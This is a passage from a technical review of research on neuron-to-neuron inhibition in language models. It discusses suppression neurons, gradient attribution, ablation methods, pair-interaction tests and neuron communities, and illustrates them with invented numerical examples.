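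This supports the idea that single neurons can erase or protect information, although Kearney chose the examples from the layer that seemed to have the most of them. (The section on self-repair covers erasure neurons found through ablation.) It doesn't show that any later neuron becomes less active as a result. Kearney also doesn't count how many of the alignments between layers are negative. Some plots in the thesis include only neurons whose output has a cosine of at least 0.4 with some neuron's input, which in GPT-2 Medium is about 13 standard deviations from zero. If one of those neurons came before a strongly opposed partner, the pair would be a good candidate for inhibition, but it would still need to be checked on real text.

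### Neurons that remove the current token

Evidence that early neurons remove information also comes from OPT, a family of ReLU models released by Meta. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that detect particular tokens. They counted a neuron if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it activated on at least 95% of those tokens' appearances. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, has 5,351 such neurons. Each neuron's tokens are usually variants of the same word.

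Voita and colleagues then compared each neuron's output weights with the vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary. They examined the most negative matches as well as the most positive ones, which earlier work had focused on. More than 80% of the token detectors write away from the tokens that activate them, while also promoting likely next tokens. They conclude that the model actively deletes the current token's identity instead of letting later additions bury it. The evidence is somewhat ambiguous because OPT uses the same token vectors for its input and for scoring its output, so writing away from a token's vector erases the token's identity and also makes the model less likely to repeat it.

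In the largest model Voita and colleagues studied, the detectors in any one layer cover no more than about 1,500 tokens, but all the layers together cover over 10,000. Each layer mostly detects tokens that no earlier layer has covered, which they interpret as a division of labour between layers. Suppression could also explain this pattern. If an early neuron removes a token's direction from the residual stream, a later neuron that reads the same direction has little left to detect. Ablating the early detectors should reveal later ones if suppression is responsible, but not if training gave each layer different tokens. The study did not include that experiment, and it concerns single tokens, not the names of entities.

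### Suppression neurons

Many late-layer neurons suppress possible outputs. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons and functions that recurred across GPT-2 models differing only in their random starting weights. They found a large family of late neurons that raise or lower the scores of a coherent set of tokens. Those that lower scores, called suppression neurons, typically appear in later layers than those that raise them. One suppression neuron makes the model less likely to predict whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.

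Suppression neurons lower the logits of specific tokens, which is called output suppression, rather than inhibiting other neurons. Researchers find them by taking the cosine between a neuron's output weights and each token's column of the unembedding matrix. A suppression neuron has strongly negative cosines for a small set of tokens and cosines near zero for most others.

Gurnee and colleagues also describe a small set of neurons that come closer to inhibition, though they suppress attention heads rather than other neurons. Each of these neurons makes a head in a later layer attend mostly to the first token of the text. The head then adds very little to the stream, so the neuron has effectively switched it off.

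Output suppression and depletion are almost separate categories. Using an adapted definition with a strict threshold, Gerstner and Schütze classified 410 of OLMo-7B's 352,256 neurons as suppression neurons and 1,319 as prediction neurons, mostly in the final layers. Only one of the 410 belongs to a depletion class. A neuron can lower a token's score without counting as a depletion neuron. For example, both input vectors of one orthogonal output neuron in layer 29 respond to "YouTube", and its output lowers the score of "YouTube" while promoting words such as "views" and "channels". The count of 410 is uncertain because a gated neuron can add or subtract its output vector, and the researchers had to guess from the weights whether each neuron usually adds or subtracts. They consider this guess not very trustworthy.

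Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, measured the fraction of prediction and suppression neurons in each layer of ordinary and looped models. A looped model runs the same block of layers several times before producing an output. The looped models tended to resemble ordinary ones. Most had these neurons mainly in the final layers, which run only once, after the loops. In Ouro, which has no such final layers, they appeared in the repeated block.

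That difference matters for inhibition because a suppression neuron in the last layer of an ordinary model can affect only the output, while in Ouro all 24 layers of the block can receive that neuron's output on the next loop. The neuron can even receive its own earlier output, so the product of its input and output weights becomes a real connection strength, apart from the effects of normalisation. A depletion neuron in a looped model could therefore inhibit itself. Blayney and colleagues did not measure such effects. They also point out that the fractions are the same on every loop because the weights do not change, so the fractions cannot show whether a neuron's effect changes as the model repeats the block.

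### From possible to actual inhibition

A negative connection has no effect while the receiving neuron is inactive, and many neurons rarely activate. In some layers of OPT-66B, more than 70% of neurons never activated on a sample of over 20 million tokens. The neurons that recur across GPT-2 models tend to have a large negative constant in their pre-activation, which keeps them inactive most of the time.

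Other neurons can also cancel an inhibitory contribution. If A contributes −3 to B's pre-activation and a neighbour of A contributes 3, B stays as active as it would have been without either of them. *RACE* (2026) makes the related point that a strongly active neuron can add little to its layer's total output if other neurons in the layer cancel what it writes. Cancellation can also happen in a layer between A and B. If A is in layer 2 and B is in layer 20, a depletion neuron in layer 10 might remove 80% of what A wrote, reducing A's total effect on B from −3 to −0.6 even though the direct connection strength is unchanged.

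Connection strengths also leave out the effects of normalisation, attention and gating, which depend on the text. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) checks cosines against actual effects, though for features extracted by a separate network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), not for neurons. For each feature, it computes the activation with and without the MLP's output in the stream, and compares the difference with the prediction from the cosine between feature directions. The equivalent test for two neurons, A and B, is to subtract A's output from the stream on a real text and see whether B becomes more active.

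## Evidence from neuron contributions on real prompts

Running a model on a prompt gives each neuron's activation and the normalisation scale, neither of which can be read from the weights alone. With these values, one can calculate how much each earlier component raised or lowered a particular neuron's input on that prompt.

### Splitting a neuron's input

In an invented example, neuron B has a normalisation scale of 2 and only three inputs: neuron A, neuron C and the token's embedding (its starting vector). The contribution formula from the first section applies to A and C. The embedding has no activation, so its contribution is its dot product with B's input weights, divided by the scale.

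| Source | Activation | Connection strength | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | – | 4.0 | +2.0 |
| Neuron C | 1 | 1.2 | +0.6 |
| Neuron A | 2 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Total | | | 1.2 |

B's pre-activation is 1.2, and so is its activation under ReLU. Since B is active and A's contribution is negative, A inhibits B on this prompt. (Without A, B would reach 2.6 if nothing else changed, an assumption that the next section examines.)

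A real neuron has far more inputs. A neuron in the seventh layer of GPT-2 small receives contributions from 18,432 earlier neurons at its own position, and also from attention heads. A later section covers how attention heads affect a recognition neuron.

The contributions always add up to the pre-activation, but how we interpret them depends on a few choices. If A and C are in the same layer and we look only at whole layers, we see a contribution of −0.8 and miss C's excitation. The baseline also matters, because if A contributes about −1.3 to B on nearly every text, only −0.1 of its −1.4 is specific to this prompt. And if the embedding activates A, the embedding's total effect on B is +0.6, which combines its direct contribution of +2.0 with an indirect −1.4 through A.

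### Contributions to a token's score

The same arithmetic applies to the model's output. If B's output weights have a dot product of −0.5 with the unembedding column for "Seattle" and the final normalisation scale is 1, then at an activation of 1.2, B contributes −0.6 to the score of "Seattle". Because B acts directly on the score, this is output suppression rather than inhibition.

A negative contribution to a token's score doesn't always make the token less likely. If a neuron contributes −0.6 to "Seattle" and −0.9 to "Portland", it raises Seattle's score relative to Portland's by 0.3. Researchers therefore often explain the difference between two tokens' scores instead of a single score.

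A neuron's effect on the answer also doesn't show how it affects other neurons. In this example, A inhibits B, and B lowers the score of "Seattle", so A raises that score through B. An inhibitory neuron can therefore help the model answer correctly, and a neuron that lowers the correct answer's score may not inhibit any other neuron.

### Tracing contributions with gradients

Calculating contributions one pair at a time is slow, and in a gated model they don't simply add up. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use gradients instead. A gradient is the rate at which one quantity changes in response to a small change in another. Their method, called RelP, has five steps:

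1. Run the model on a prompt and choose a quantity to explain, such as the score of "have" minus the score of "has".
2. Build a simplified copy of the model for this prompt by freezing the normalisation scales, the attention weights and the multiplier between 0 and 1 inside Swish.
3. In the copy, compute the gradient of the chosen quantity with respect to each neuron's activation, and multiply it by that activation. The result is the neuron's attribution, an estimate of its contribution.
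4. For a pair of neurons, treat the later neuron's activation as the quantity to explain. The earlier neuron's activation times the gradient gives a signed score for the connection, or edge, between them. Blocking gradients through the MLPs in between leaves only the direct effect.
5. Keep the neurons or edges with the largest scores, and test them in the original model.

After step 2, a gated neuron is the product of a constant, its gate value and its linear value, so ordinary gradients would count its activation twice. The gated neuron from the first section, with a gate value of 3 and a linear value of 2, has an activation of 5.7. Ordinary gradients would attribute 5.7 to the inputs of the gate and another 5.7 to the inputs of the linear part. Arora and colleagues therefore halve the gradient at the product, so that the attributions sum to 5.7.

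Because of the halving, each score is a share of the total and can be much smaller than the effect of removing the source. If A contributes −1 to this neuron's gate value, the edge score is about −0.95, but removing A would raise the neuron's activation by 2.1. An active ReLU neuron such as B has no product to halve, so the edge score is A's contribution of −1.4.

### How sparse and faithful the circuits are

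The main test uses incomplete sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb has to agree with "secretaries". The sentences come in pairs, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. For each of four sentence types, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to find the relevant neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and 40 other pairs to evaluate them.

A circuit is faithful if the model still prefers the right verb when every neuron outside the circuit is set to its average activation. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit preserves the whole difference between the two verbs' scores, measured from a baseline with all neurons ablated. Completeness measures how much of the difference remains when the circuit itself is ablated, and its ideal value is 0.

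About 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both measures. This count treats the same neuron at two positions as two neurons, and the model has over 450,000 neurons at each position. Earlier studies had found neurons much less sparse than the features of sparse autoencoders, partly because those studies used the entries of the vector that an MLP writes to the residual stream. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Results for two Gemma 2 models were similar. So it is reasonable to look for inhibition at the level of single neurons, at least for this grammatical task.

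The connections are much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 neurons with the highest attribution, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. They describe this as 10% of the candidates, but they also give a maximum of 500,000 candidates, so the share would be at least 20%. If all 1,000 neurons stay in the circuit, each receives about 100 edges on average. An inhibitory effect on one of them could easily come from dozens of weak edges rather than one strong inhibitor.

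A second test is closer to factual recall. The researchers asked the instruction-tuned version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" From the 257 neurons with high attribution on this question, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for producing a capital. They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the Texas group led the model to name capitals of other states. Because the researchers chose a separate factor for each group, the test is better evidence of what effects the neurons can have than of how much they normally contribute.

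Rescaling the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 by a factor between 0 and 2 switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions.

### Does the method find negative edges?

Arora and colleagues rank edges by size regardless of sign, so strong negative edges remain in their circuits. But they don't evaluate negative edges separately from positive ones, and they don't describe any neuron that inhibits another in the Texas circuit.

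They do report neurons with negative attributions to the output. On addition problems, for example, one neuron in the last layer had an average attribution of −1.77% when the sum ended in 2, and almost none otherwise. Since no neurons come after the last layer, this neuron can only be suppressing the output directly, rather than inhibiting other neurons.

The sign of an edge is also easy to misread, because the researchers rescale the edge scores before ranking them. They divide each score by the later neuron's activation and multiply it by that neuron's own attribution. The result, which they call attribution flow, measures how much of the final score passes through the connection. For the invented neuron B, with an activation of 1.2, the flow would be:

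| Connection | Contribution to B | B's attribution to the answer | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1.4 | +0.6 | −0.7 |
| A to B | −1.4 | −0.6 | +0.7 |
| C to B | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| C to B | +0.6 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

A inhibits B in the first two rows, but the flow is positive when B hurts the answer. In the last row, the flow is negative even though C excites B. So the number of negative flows is not the number of inhibitory connections. A better measure is the edge score divided by the later neuron's activation, without the second factor. It is negative whenever the source pushes the later neuron towards zero, including in gated models.

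A more serious problem is that gradients are worst at detecting inhibition when it succeeds. Suppose A contributes −8 to the gate value of the gated neuron above, lowering it from 3 to −5. This reduces the neuron's activation from 5.7 to −0.07, almost silencing it, but A's edge score is only −0.05. For a ReLU neuron with a negative pre-activation, the gradient and the edge score are both exactly zero. The silenced neuron also has almost no attribution of its own, so it would probably not be among the 1,000 neurons whose edges the researchers examined.

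Integrated gradients, an older method, can avoid this problem. It increases A's activation from zero to its actual value in small steps and averages the gradient over those steps. The later neuron is active at the start, so the average captures its decline. In Arora and colleagues' comparison, a version of integrated gradients found edges that were less faithful than RelP's, but the comparison also started from neurons with high attribution, which excludes most silenced neurons.

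Another option is to score how much each neuron changes between two prompts. This method would include the basketball neuron from the earlier toy example, which is active on "Michael Jordan" and silent on "Michael Duncan". One would still have to find out whether another neuron suppressed the basketball neuron on "Michael Duncan" or whether it merely lacked excitation.

### Neurons that help and neurons that hinder

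In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) look for neurons that raise a model's performance and neurons that lower it. They call those that lower it "bad" or inhibitory, by analogy with opposing pathways in the brain. Their method, NeuronLLM, scores neurons using four-option multiple-choice questions.

The score is an integrated gradient of the right option's probability, with the neuron's activation rising from zero in 16 steps. It approximates how much the neuron changes that probability. If the right option has a probability of 0.5 with the neuron and 0.7 without it, the score is about −0.2. The four options' probabilities sum to one, so a neuron that boosts all four options equally has a score of zero.

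To reduce the influence of lucky guesses, Li and colleagues ask the model each question three times, with the options in a different order each time, and add up the scores. They do this for five questions per task and take the 5,000 highest-scoring and 5,000 lowest-scoring neurons for each question. They discard any neuron that is in the top group for one question and the bottom group for another, then sum the remaining scores. The 100 highest-scoring neurons form the helpful group for the task, and the 100 lowest-scoring form the hindering group.

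They then tested the groups on 100 other questions for each of four tasks: recognising names, finding phrases, judging sentiment and commonsense reasoning. To lower the model's accuracy, they set helpful neurons to zero and doubled hindering ones, and to raise it they did the reverse. They always changed 100 neurons in total, or 0.03% of those in Llama 2 7B. The table gives the average change in that model's accuracy, relative to its original accuracy.

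| Neurons changed | Attempt to lower accuracy | Attempt to raise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful only | −42.1% | +14.3% |
| Hindering only | −44.6% | +10.8% |
| Best mixture | −51.4% | +16.7% |

The best alternative method, which finds only helpful neurons, could lower accuracy by 34.6% or raise it by 8.9%. Changing random neurons or the most active ones had almost no effect, so the scores identify influential neurons. The effects were also large in Baichuan 2 7B but smaller in Llama 2 13B, where the best mixtures could lower accuracy by 33.0% or raise it by 9.2%.

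The advantage of mixtures is weak evidence that the two groups interact, though Li and colleagues cite it as support. They varied the share of helpful neurons from 0 to 100% in steps of 10%, with hindering neurons making up the rest, and reported the best result, which could hardly be worse than that of either group alone. A mixture can also outperform a single group without any interaction, because the 50 strongest neurons from each group may have more effect than the 100 strongest from one.

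The experiments measure how neurons affect the model's answer, but not how they affect each other's activations, so they don't show whether hindering neurons inhibit other neurons. A hindering neuron might inhibit a helpful one, or it might directly raise the score of a wrong option or lower the score of the right one. Some neurons also help with one task and hinder another, so a neuron is "bad" only relative to a particular task.

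### Correlations between neurons

Another way to look for interactions is to record which neurons tend to be active together. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) borrow this approach from brain imaging. For each text of 256 to 1,024 tokens, they correlate the activity of every pair of units in a layer across the tokens. Their units are entries of the layer's hidden state, not MLP neurons, and each layer of the small model Pythia-160M has 768 of them.

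Zheng and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. The neural network explained 91% of the variation in perplexity between texts when given these networks of correlations, compared with 39% when given activations instead.

Some units, called hubs, correlate strongly with many others. Of the 50 leading hubs in two Qwen2.5 models, nearly 40 were hubs on every text. In five Qwen2.5 models, zeroing the top 1% of hubs in a middle layer reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 45% to 70%. Zeroing random units reduced accuracy by less than 1%, and zeroing the most active units reduced it less than zeroing the hubs did.

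The hubs matter, but the experiment doesn't identify which units they act on or whether they raise or lower those units' activations. Correlation is symmetric, so it doesn't show which of two units affects the other. All the units are also in one layer, where a correlation usually reflects a shared input.

The sign of a correlation doesn't reliably indicate inhibition either. Suppose an input *x* activates A and also contributes 2*x* to B, while A contributes −1.4*x*. B's pre-activation is then 0.6*x*. When *x* is positive, A and B have a perfect positive correlation, even though A removes 70% of B's activity. Conversely, a neuron that detects digits and one that detects letters would be negatively correlated even with no connection between them.

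### A neuron that marks a path without controlling it

The last MLP of GPT-2 Small contains a case of negative correlation without inhibition. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) analysed all 3,072 of its neurons on 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. One of them, N2123, is strongly active on 11.3% of tokens, typically where the context provides little information for predicting the next token, such as in fragments of rare words. On these tokens, other neurons also become active and adjust the prediction. Seven "consensus" neurons are instead active on ordinary, predictable text. As more of the seven become active, the share of tokens on which N2123 is strongly active falls by 94.3 percentage points. A randomly initialised model does not show this pattern.

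The consensus neurons can't inhibit N2123, because all eight neurons are in the same layer. N2123 and the consensus neurons presumably respond to opposite properties of the residual stream.

N2123 has almost no influence on which path the layer uses to process a token, although it reliably marks the active path and so also looks like a switch. Balogh reports from an earlier experiment that setting the neuron to zero changes perplexity by less than 0.1%.

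The size of a contribution can be just as misleading. N2123 is one of five neurons that are nearly always active together and push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "and". On tokens where N2123 is strongly active, this group supplies 54% of the size of the layer's output, but zeroing all five raises perplexity by only 0.2%. Ten other neurons, which mostly lower the scores of wrong candidates, supply 23%, but perplexity rises by 1.3% when Balogh zeroes them.

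Attribution scores were no more reliable on factual prompts. Following an earlier method for locating "knowledge neurons", Balogh used integrated gradients to find the 20 neurons in this layer with the highest attribution scores for each of 20 facts. Setting them to zero raised the probability of the correct answer on 17 of the 20 prompts, and by 8.0 percentage points on average over all 20. Balogh concludes that these neurons favour common words over the factual answer, which attention has already supplied. The result covers only the last layer of one small model, and neurons in earlier layers may behave differently.

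## Evidence from ablating neurons singly and in pairs

The contribution formula shows how much neuron A suppresses neuron B on a given prompt if nothing else in the model changes. Ablation removes that condition, because researchers replace A's activation, let the rest of the model recompute, and observe the effect on B.

Ablation can also detect inhibition that gradients miss. Suppose the embedding contributed only +0.6 to the invented neuron B from the last section, instead of +2.0. B's pre-activation would be −0.2 and its activation zero, so A's edge score would be zero too. But setting A to zero would raise B's activation to 1.2, showing that A inhibits B.

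### The direct test

A direct test for inhibition has four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and record B's activation.
2. Run it again with A ablated, and record how much B's activation changes.
3. Repeat step 2 with random neurons from A's layer that are about as active as A on this text and have output vectors of similar length.
4. Repeat the whole procedure on many texts.

Neuron A inhibits neuron B if ablating A consistently raises B's activation, and raises it more than ablating random neurons does. This comparison is needed because ablating any neuron slightly changes the residual stream, and for roughly half of all neurons, that change would raise B's activation by chance. Researchers who search a layer for the neuron whose ablation raises B's activation the most also need to confirm the result on new texts, because some neuron will rank first even if none inhibits B. Ablating another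 neuron in B's layer should leave B's activation at the same position unchanged, so researchers can use this test to check their code for errors.

Published ablation studies usually measure the model's output instead of B's activation, so they provide only indirect evidence about inhibition. They do show how much the details of an ablation matter.

### What to replace the activation with

In the invented example, neuron A has an activation of 2 and contributes −1.4 to neuron B. The table shows how four kinds of ablation affect B if the normalisation scale and B's other inputs stay the same.

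| Ablation | Replacement for A's activation | A's contribution | B's pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 (unchanged) | −1.4 | 1.2 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Mean | 1.4, its average over many texts | −1.0 | 1.6 |
| Counterfactual | 3, its value on a chosen second prompt | −2.1 | 0.5 |
| Optimal | 1.8, the constant that disturbs the output least | −1.3 | 1.3 |

Zero ablation removes all of A's inhibition. Mean ablation keeps the −1.0 that A contributes on a typical text, so B rises by only 0.4, the part of the inhibition that is specific to this prompt. Zero ablation is the better choice for finding out whether A holds B down at all, and mean ablation for finding out whether A does so especially for a particular entity. (Negative ablation, which the experiments on entity cells use, would reverse A's contribution to +1.4 and raise B to 4.0.)

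Counterfactual ablation can move B in either direction. In this example, A is more active on the second prompt, so B falls to 0.5. Anyone who assumed that ablation always weakens A would wrongly conclude that A excites B. But this method can reveal an inhibitor that is inactive on the original prompt. In the crossed-names example, zeroing the "Michael Duncan" neuron has no effect on "Michael Jordan", but giving it its "Michael Duncan" activation of 1 would silence the basketball neuron.

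*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why an ablation harms a model: deletion, which removes information that later components need, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Spoofing can make the model treat the input as a different one or give it a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the ablated component's output with the constant that keeps the model's output closest to the original, on average over a task.

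They compared the methods in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. On this account, most of the damage from the older methods was spoofing. However, the components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks. The ratios could be quite different for single neurons, which are often inactive.

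Optimal ablation can also hide inhibition, because it replaces a neuron's activation with the constant that is best for the model's output. If A keeps a harmful neuron quiet on nearly every text, the best constant for A will probably keep that neuron quiet too, and the ablation would then hide the inhibition that zero ablation reveals.

The choice of method also affects which layers seem to matter for factual recall. Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL originally added noise to the subject's token vectors. Li and Janson replaced those vectors with an optimised constant and restored the original outputs of five attention layers at a time at the last token of the prompt. Restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability of the correct answer, whereas no group of five recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7%, compared with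 7.0% with noise. The measured effect of attention is therefore concentrated in fewer layers under the new method.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compared three methods on neurons. They ablated the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution for one task, then tested the model on a different task. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct when both tasks belonged to the same domain.

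| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Under all three methods (zero, mean and counterfactual ablation), ablating a domain's neurons harmed performance in that domain more than in the others. The main conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the method, though the size of the effect does. In physical reasoning, counterfactual ablation caused over eight times as much damage as mean ablation. Neither zero nor mean ablation was consistently more damaging than the other.

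Counterfactual ablation did the most damage in Han and colleagues' comparison, but in Li and Janson's it came closest to optimal ablation, the mildest method. The results differ because the two studies chose the second prompt differently. Li and Janson swapped in random names, which mostly removes information about the right answer. Han and colleagues used a prompt with a different correct answer, so the replacement activations pushed the model towards a wrong one. An inhibition experiment that uses counterfactual ablation therefore has to report A's activation on both prompts.

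Han and colleagues criticise zero ablation because zero may lie outside a neuron's natural range. This worry is reasonable when removing thousands of neurons at once, or a neuron that is always active. It matters less for a single ReLU neuron that is inactive on most texts, because zero is its most common value.

### Separating the routes from A to B

In a real model, removing A also changes the normalisation scale and the neurons between A and B. Suppose neuron C lies between them and A excites it, so that ablating A reduces C's contribution to B from +0.6 to +0.2. Suppose also that removing A's output lowers the scale from 2 to 1.9. By holding some of these quantities at their original values, one can measure each route separately:

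| Held at its original value | B's pre-activation after zeroing A |
|---|---|
| The scale and C | 2.6 |
| The scale only | 2.2 |
| Nothing | 2.3 |

Losing A's direct inhibition raises B by 1.4, losing C's support lowers it by 0.4, and the smaller scale raises it by 0.1, for a total rise of 1.1. Zero ablation adds new evidence only when the rest of the model is allowed to respond. When everything else is frozen, it gives exactly the contribution that the formula predicts.

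The scale matters far more for a neuron with a very large output. Suppose neuron D has such an output but a connection strength of zero to B, and B's inputs add up to 2.4 before normalisation. If removing D lowers the scale from 2 to 1.6, B's pre-activation rises from 1.2 to 1.5. With the scale frozen, removing D doesn't change B. D therefore suppresses B only through the scale, and the contribution formula leaves out this untargeted suppression.

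In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) used this kind of comparison to explain "entropy neurons" in the last layer. These neurons have large output weights but hardly affect any token's score directly, because they write mostly in directions that the unembedding matrix ignores. Their output still increases the size of the residual stream, which raises the final normalisation scale and shrinks the differences between all the scores. For instance, if "Seattle" leads its only rival by 2, its probability is 88%. Doubling the scale halves the lead and reduces the probability to 73%. Freezing the scale removes this effect.

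Entropy neurons make a model less confident without singling out any token. Because they are in the last layer, they have no later neurons to inhibit. If a neuron in an early layer worked the same way, researchers who ablated it without freezing the normalization scale could mistake its general effect for inhibition of whichever neuron they recorded.

### Ablating two neurons together

Researchers can also look for an interaction through the model's output. They ablate A alone, B alone and both together, and calculate

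**I(A, B) = F(both) − F(A) − F(B)**

where *F* is the change in the log-probability of the correct answer (the logarithm of its probability). If the two neurons affect the answer independently, their effects add up and *I* is zero. The table works through four invented cases.

| Case | F(A) | F(B) | F(both) | I | B's activation when A is ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A inhibits B, and B supports the answer | +0.4 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.4 | Rises |
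| A and B are backups for each other | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1.5 | −1.3 | May stay the same |
| A excites B, and B supports the answer | −0.4 | −1.0 | −1.0 | +0.4 | Falls |
| A inhibits B, and B opposes the answer | −0.4 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.4 | Rises |

When neuron A inhibits a neuron B that promotes the answer, removing A lets B activate more strongly, and the answer's log-probability rises by 0.4. Removing B alone lowers it by 1.0. Once B is gone, removing A has no further effect, because A acts on the answer only through B. Removing both therefore changes the log-probability by −1.0, while the separate effects sum to −0.6.

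Two neurons that back each other up also have a negative *I*, because the model can compensate for losing either one but not both. A negative *I* therefore doesn't establish inhibition. Inhibition can also produce a positive *I*, since *I* is +0.4 both when A excites a helpful neuron B and when A inhibits a harmful one. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring B's activation.

Single ablations can't always distinguish an inhibitor from a backup, because a neuron can have more than one effect. Removing the inhibitor in the first row improved the answer, while removing a backup made it slightly worse. But if that inhibitor also added 0.5 to the answer's log-probability directly, removing it would change the log-probability by −0.1, the same as removing a backup. F(both) would be −1.5, also the same as for the backups, and *I* would still be −0.4.

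Two neurons can even look like backups without any change in each other's activations. Suppose the correct answer's score is 5.6 higher than that of its only rival, and A and B each supply 3.4 of this lead. Removing one neuron leaves a lead of 2.2, which lowers the log-probability by only 0.1. Removing both leaves the answer 1.2 behind, which lowers it by 1.5. These are the backup figures from the table, and they arise entirely from the softmax. Measured by the lead itself, the effects are −3.4, −3.4 and −6.8, so *I* is zero. Score differences are therefore a safer basis for this test than log-probabilities. (Later components may also respond to the loss of A by becoming more active, which is self-repair, the subject of the next section.)

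### A pair test on refusals

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, ran such a test in two instruction-tuned models, but the task was refusing harmful requests, not recalling facts. Their *F* is the change in a score difference: the average score of tokens that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", minus the average score of tokens that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure". They tested 184 pairs from the 30 highest-ranked neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 pairs from the top 20 in Qwen3-4B. The two neurons in each pair were in different layers, so the earlier one could in principle inhibit the later one.

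The largest interactions were between nearby late layers, such as layers 25 and 27 in Llama and 34 and 35 in Qwen. For each of 16 prompts, Liu and colleagues summed all the interactions and compared the total with the error from treating the neurons as independent. The correlation was 0.20 in Llama and 0.18 in Qwen. They conclude that the interactions are noise and that neurons can be ranked by their separate effects.

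This is weak evidence against inhibition. With 16 prompts, a measured correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. Adding up the interactions also lets positive and negative ones cancel. Twenty strong interactions, ten with an *I* of −0.4 and ten with +0.4, would sum to zero. The paper reports neither the signs of the individual interactions nor the activation of the second neuron.

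The choice of neurons is also a problem, because the ranking multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by its direct effect on the refusal score. A neuron that works only by inhibiting other neurons has no direct effect, so the inhibitor in the first row of the table above would score zero and not be tested. A search for inhibition would have to include neurons with strongly negative contributions to other neurons, whatever their direct effect on the output.

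Liu and colleagues also argue that the effects of two neurons in the same layer must add up exactly, because neither can change the other's activation. They are right about the activations, but the effects may still not add up, because later layers can respond nonlinearly to the neurons' combined output. Same-layer pairs would make a good control group. Since neither neuron can inhibit the other, any interaction between them shows how large *I* can become without inhibition within the pair.

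### Testing every subset of a small group

Testing neurons in pairs can miss interactions among larger groups. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used ten million prompts to look for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly had high attribution on the same prompts. One of these "communities" has six neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, and after "an" it promotes words that begin with a vowel.

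The measure of damage was KL divergence, which is zero if two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", zeroing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing nearly all the MLP neurons in the same six layers, including the community, gave a median of only 3.15.

On these prompts, the model did worse without the six-neuron community than without almost all the neurons in its layers. Some of the other neurons must push the prediction in the wrong direction when the community is missing. The community may normally inhibit those neurons, or it may outweigh them in the residual stream. Recording the other neurons' activations with and without the community would distinguish the two explanations, but the experiment measured only the output.

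To see how the six neurons work together, Shilov and colleagues first removed all other MLP neurons in those layers except four that have high attribution on many kinds of prompt. They then tested all 64 subsets of the community on 100 prompts. The table shows some of the results.

| Community neurons kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
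| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| The one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing either the layer 5 neuron or the layer 14 neuron alone does almost no harm, but removing both raises the divergence by about 0.6, as expected if each backs up the other. Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting, in which neurons contribute unequally and partly interchangeably to the same result.

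The interaction also depends on which other neurons remain. Removing the layer 5 neuron makes hardly any difference while the other five are in place, but when only it and the layer 14 neuron are left, removing it raises the divergence from 0.07 to 0.68. A pair test on the intact model would therefore give a different result from one on a reduced model. In the reduced model, the remaining neurons also receive inputs they would not normally receive.

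The results don't show whether the layer 5 neuron changes the activation of the layer 14 neuron. The same divergences could occur if the two neurons write in similar directions without affecting each other, or if the layer 5 neuron partly inhibits the layer 14 neuron, which then becomes more active when the layer 5 neuron is ablated.

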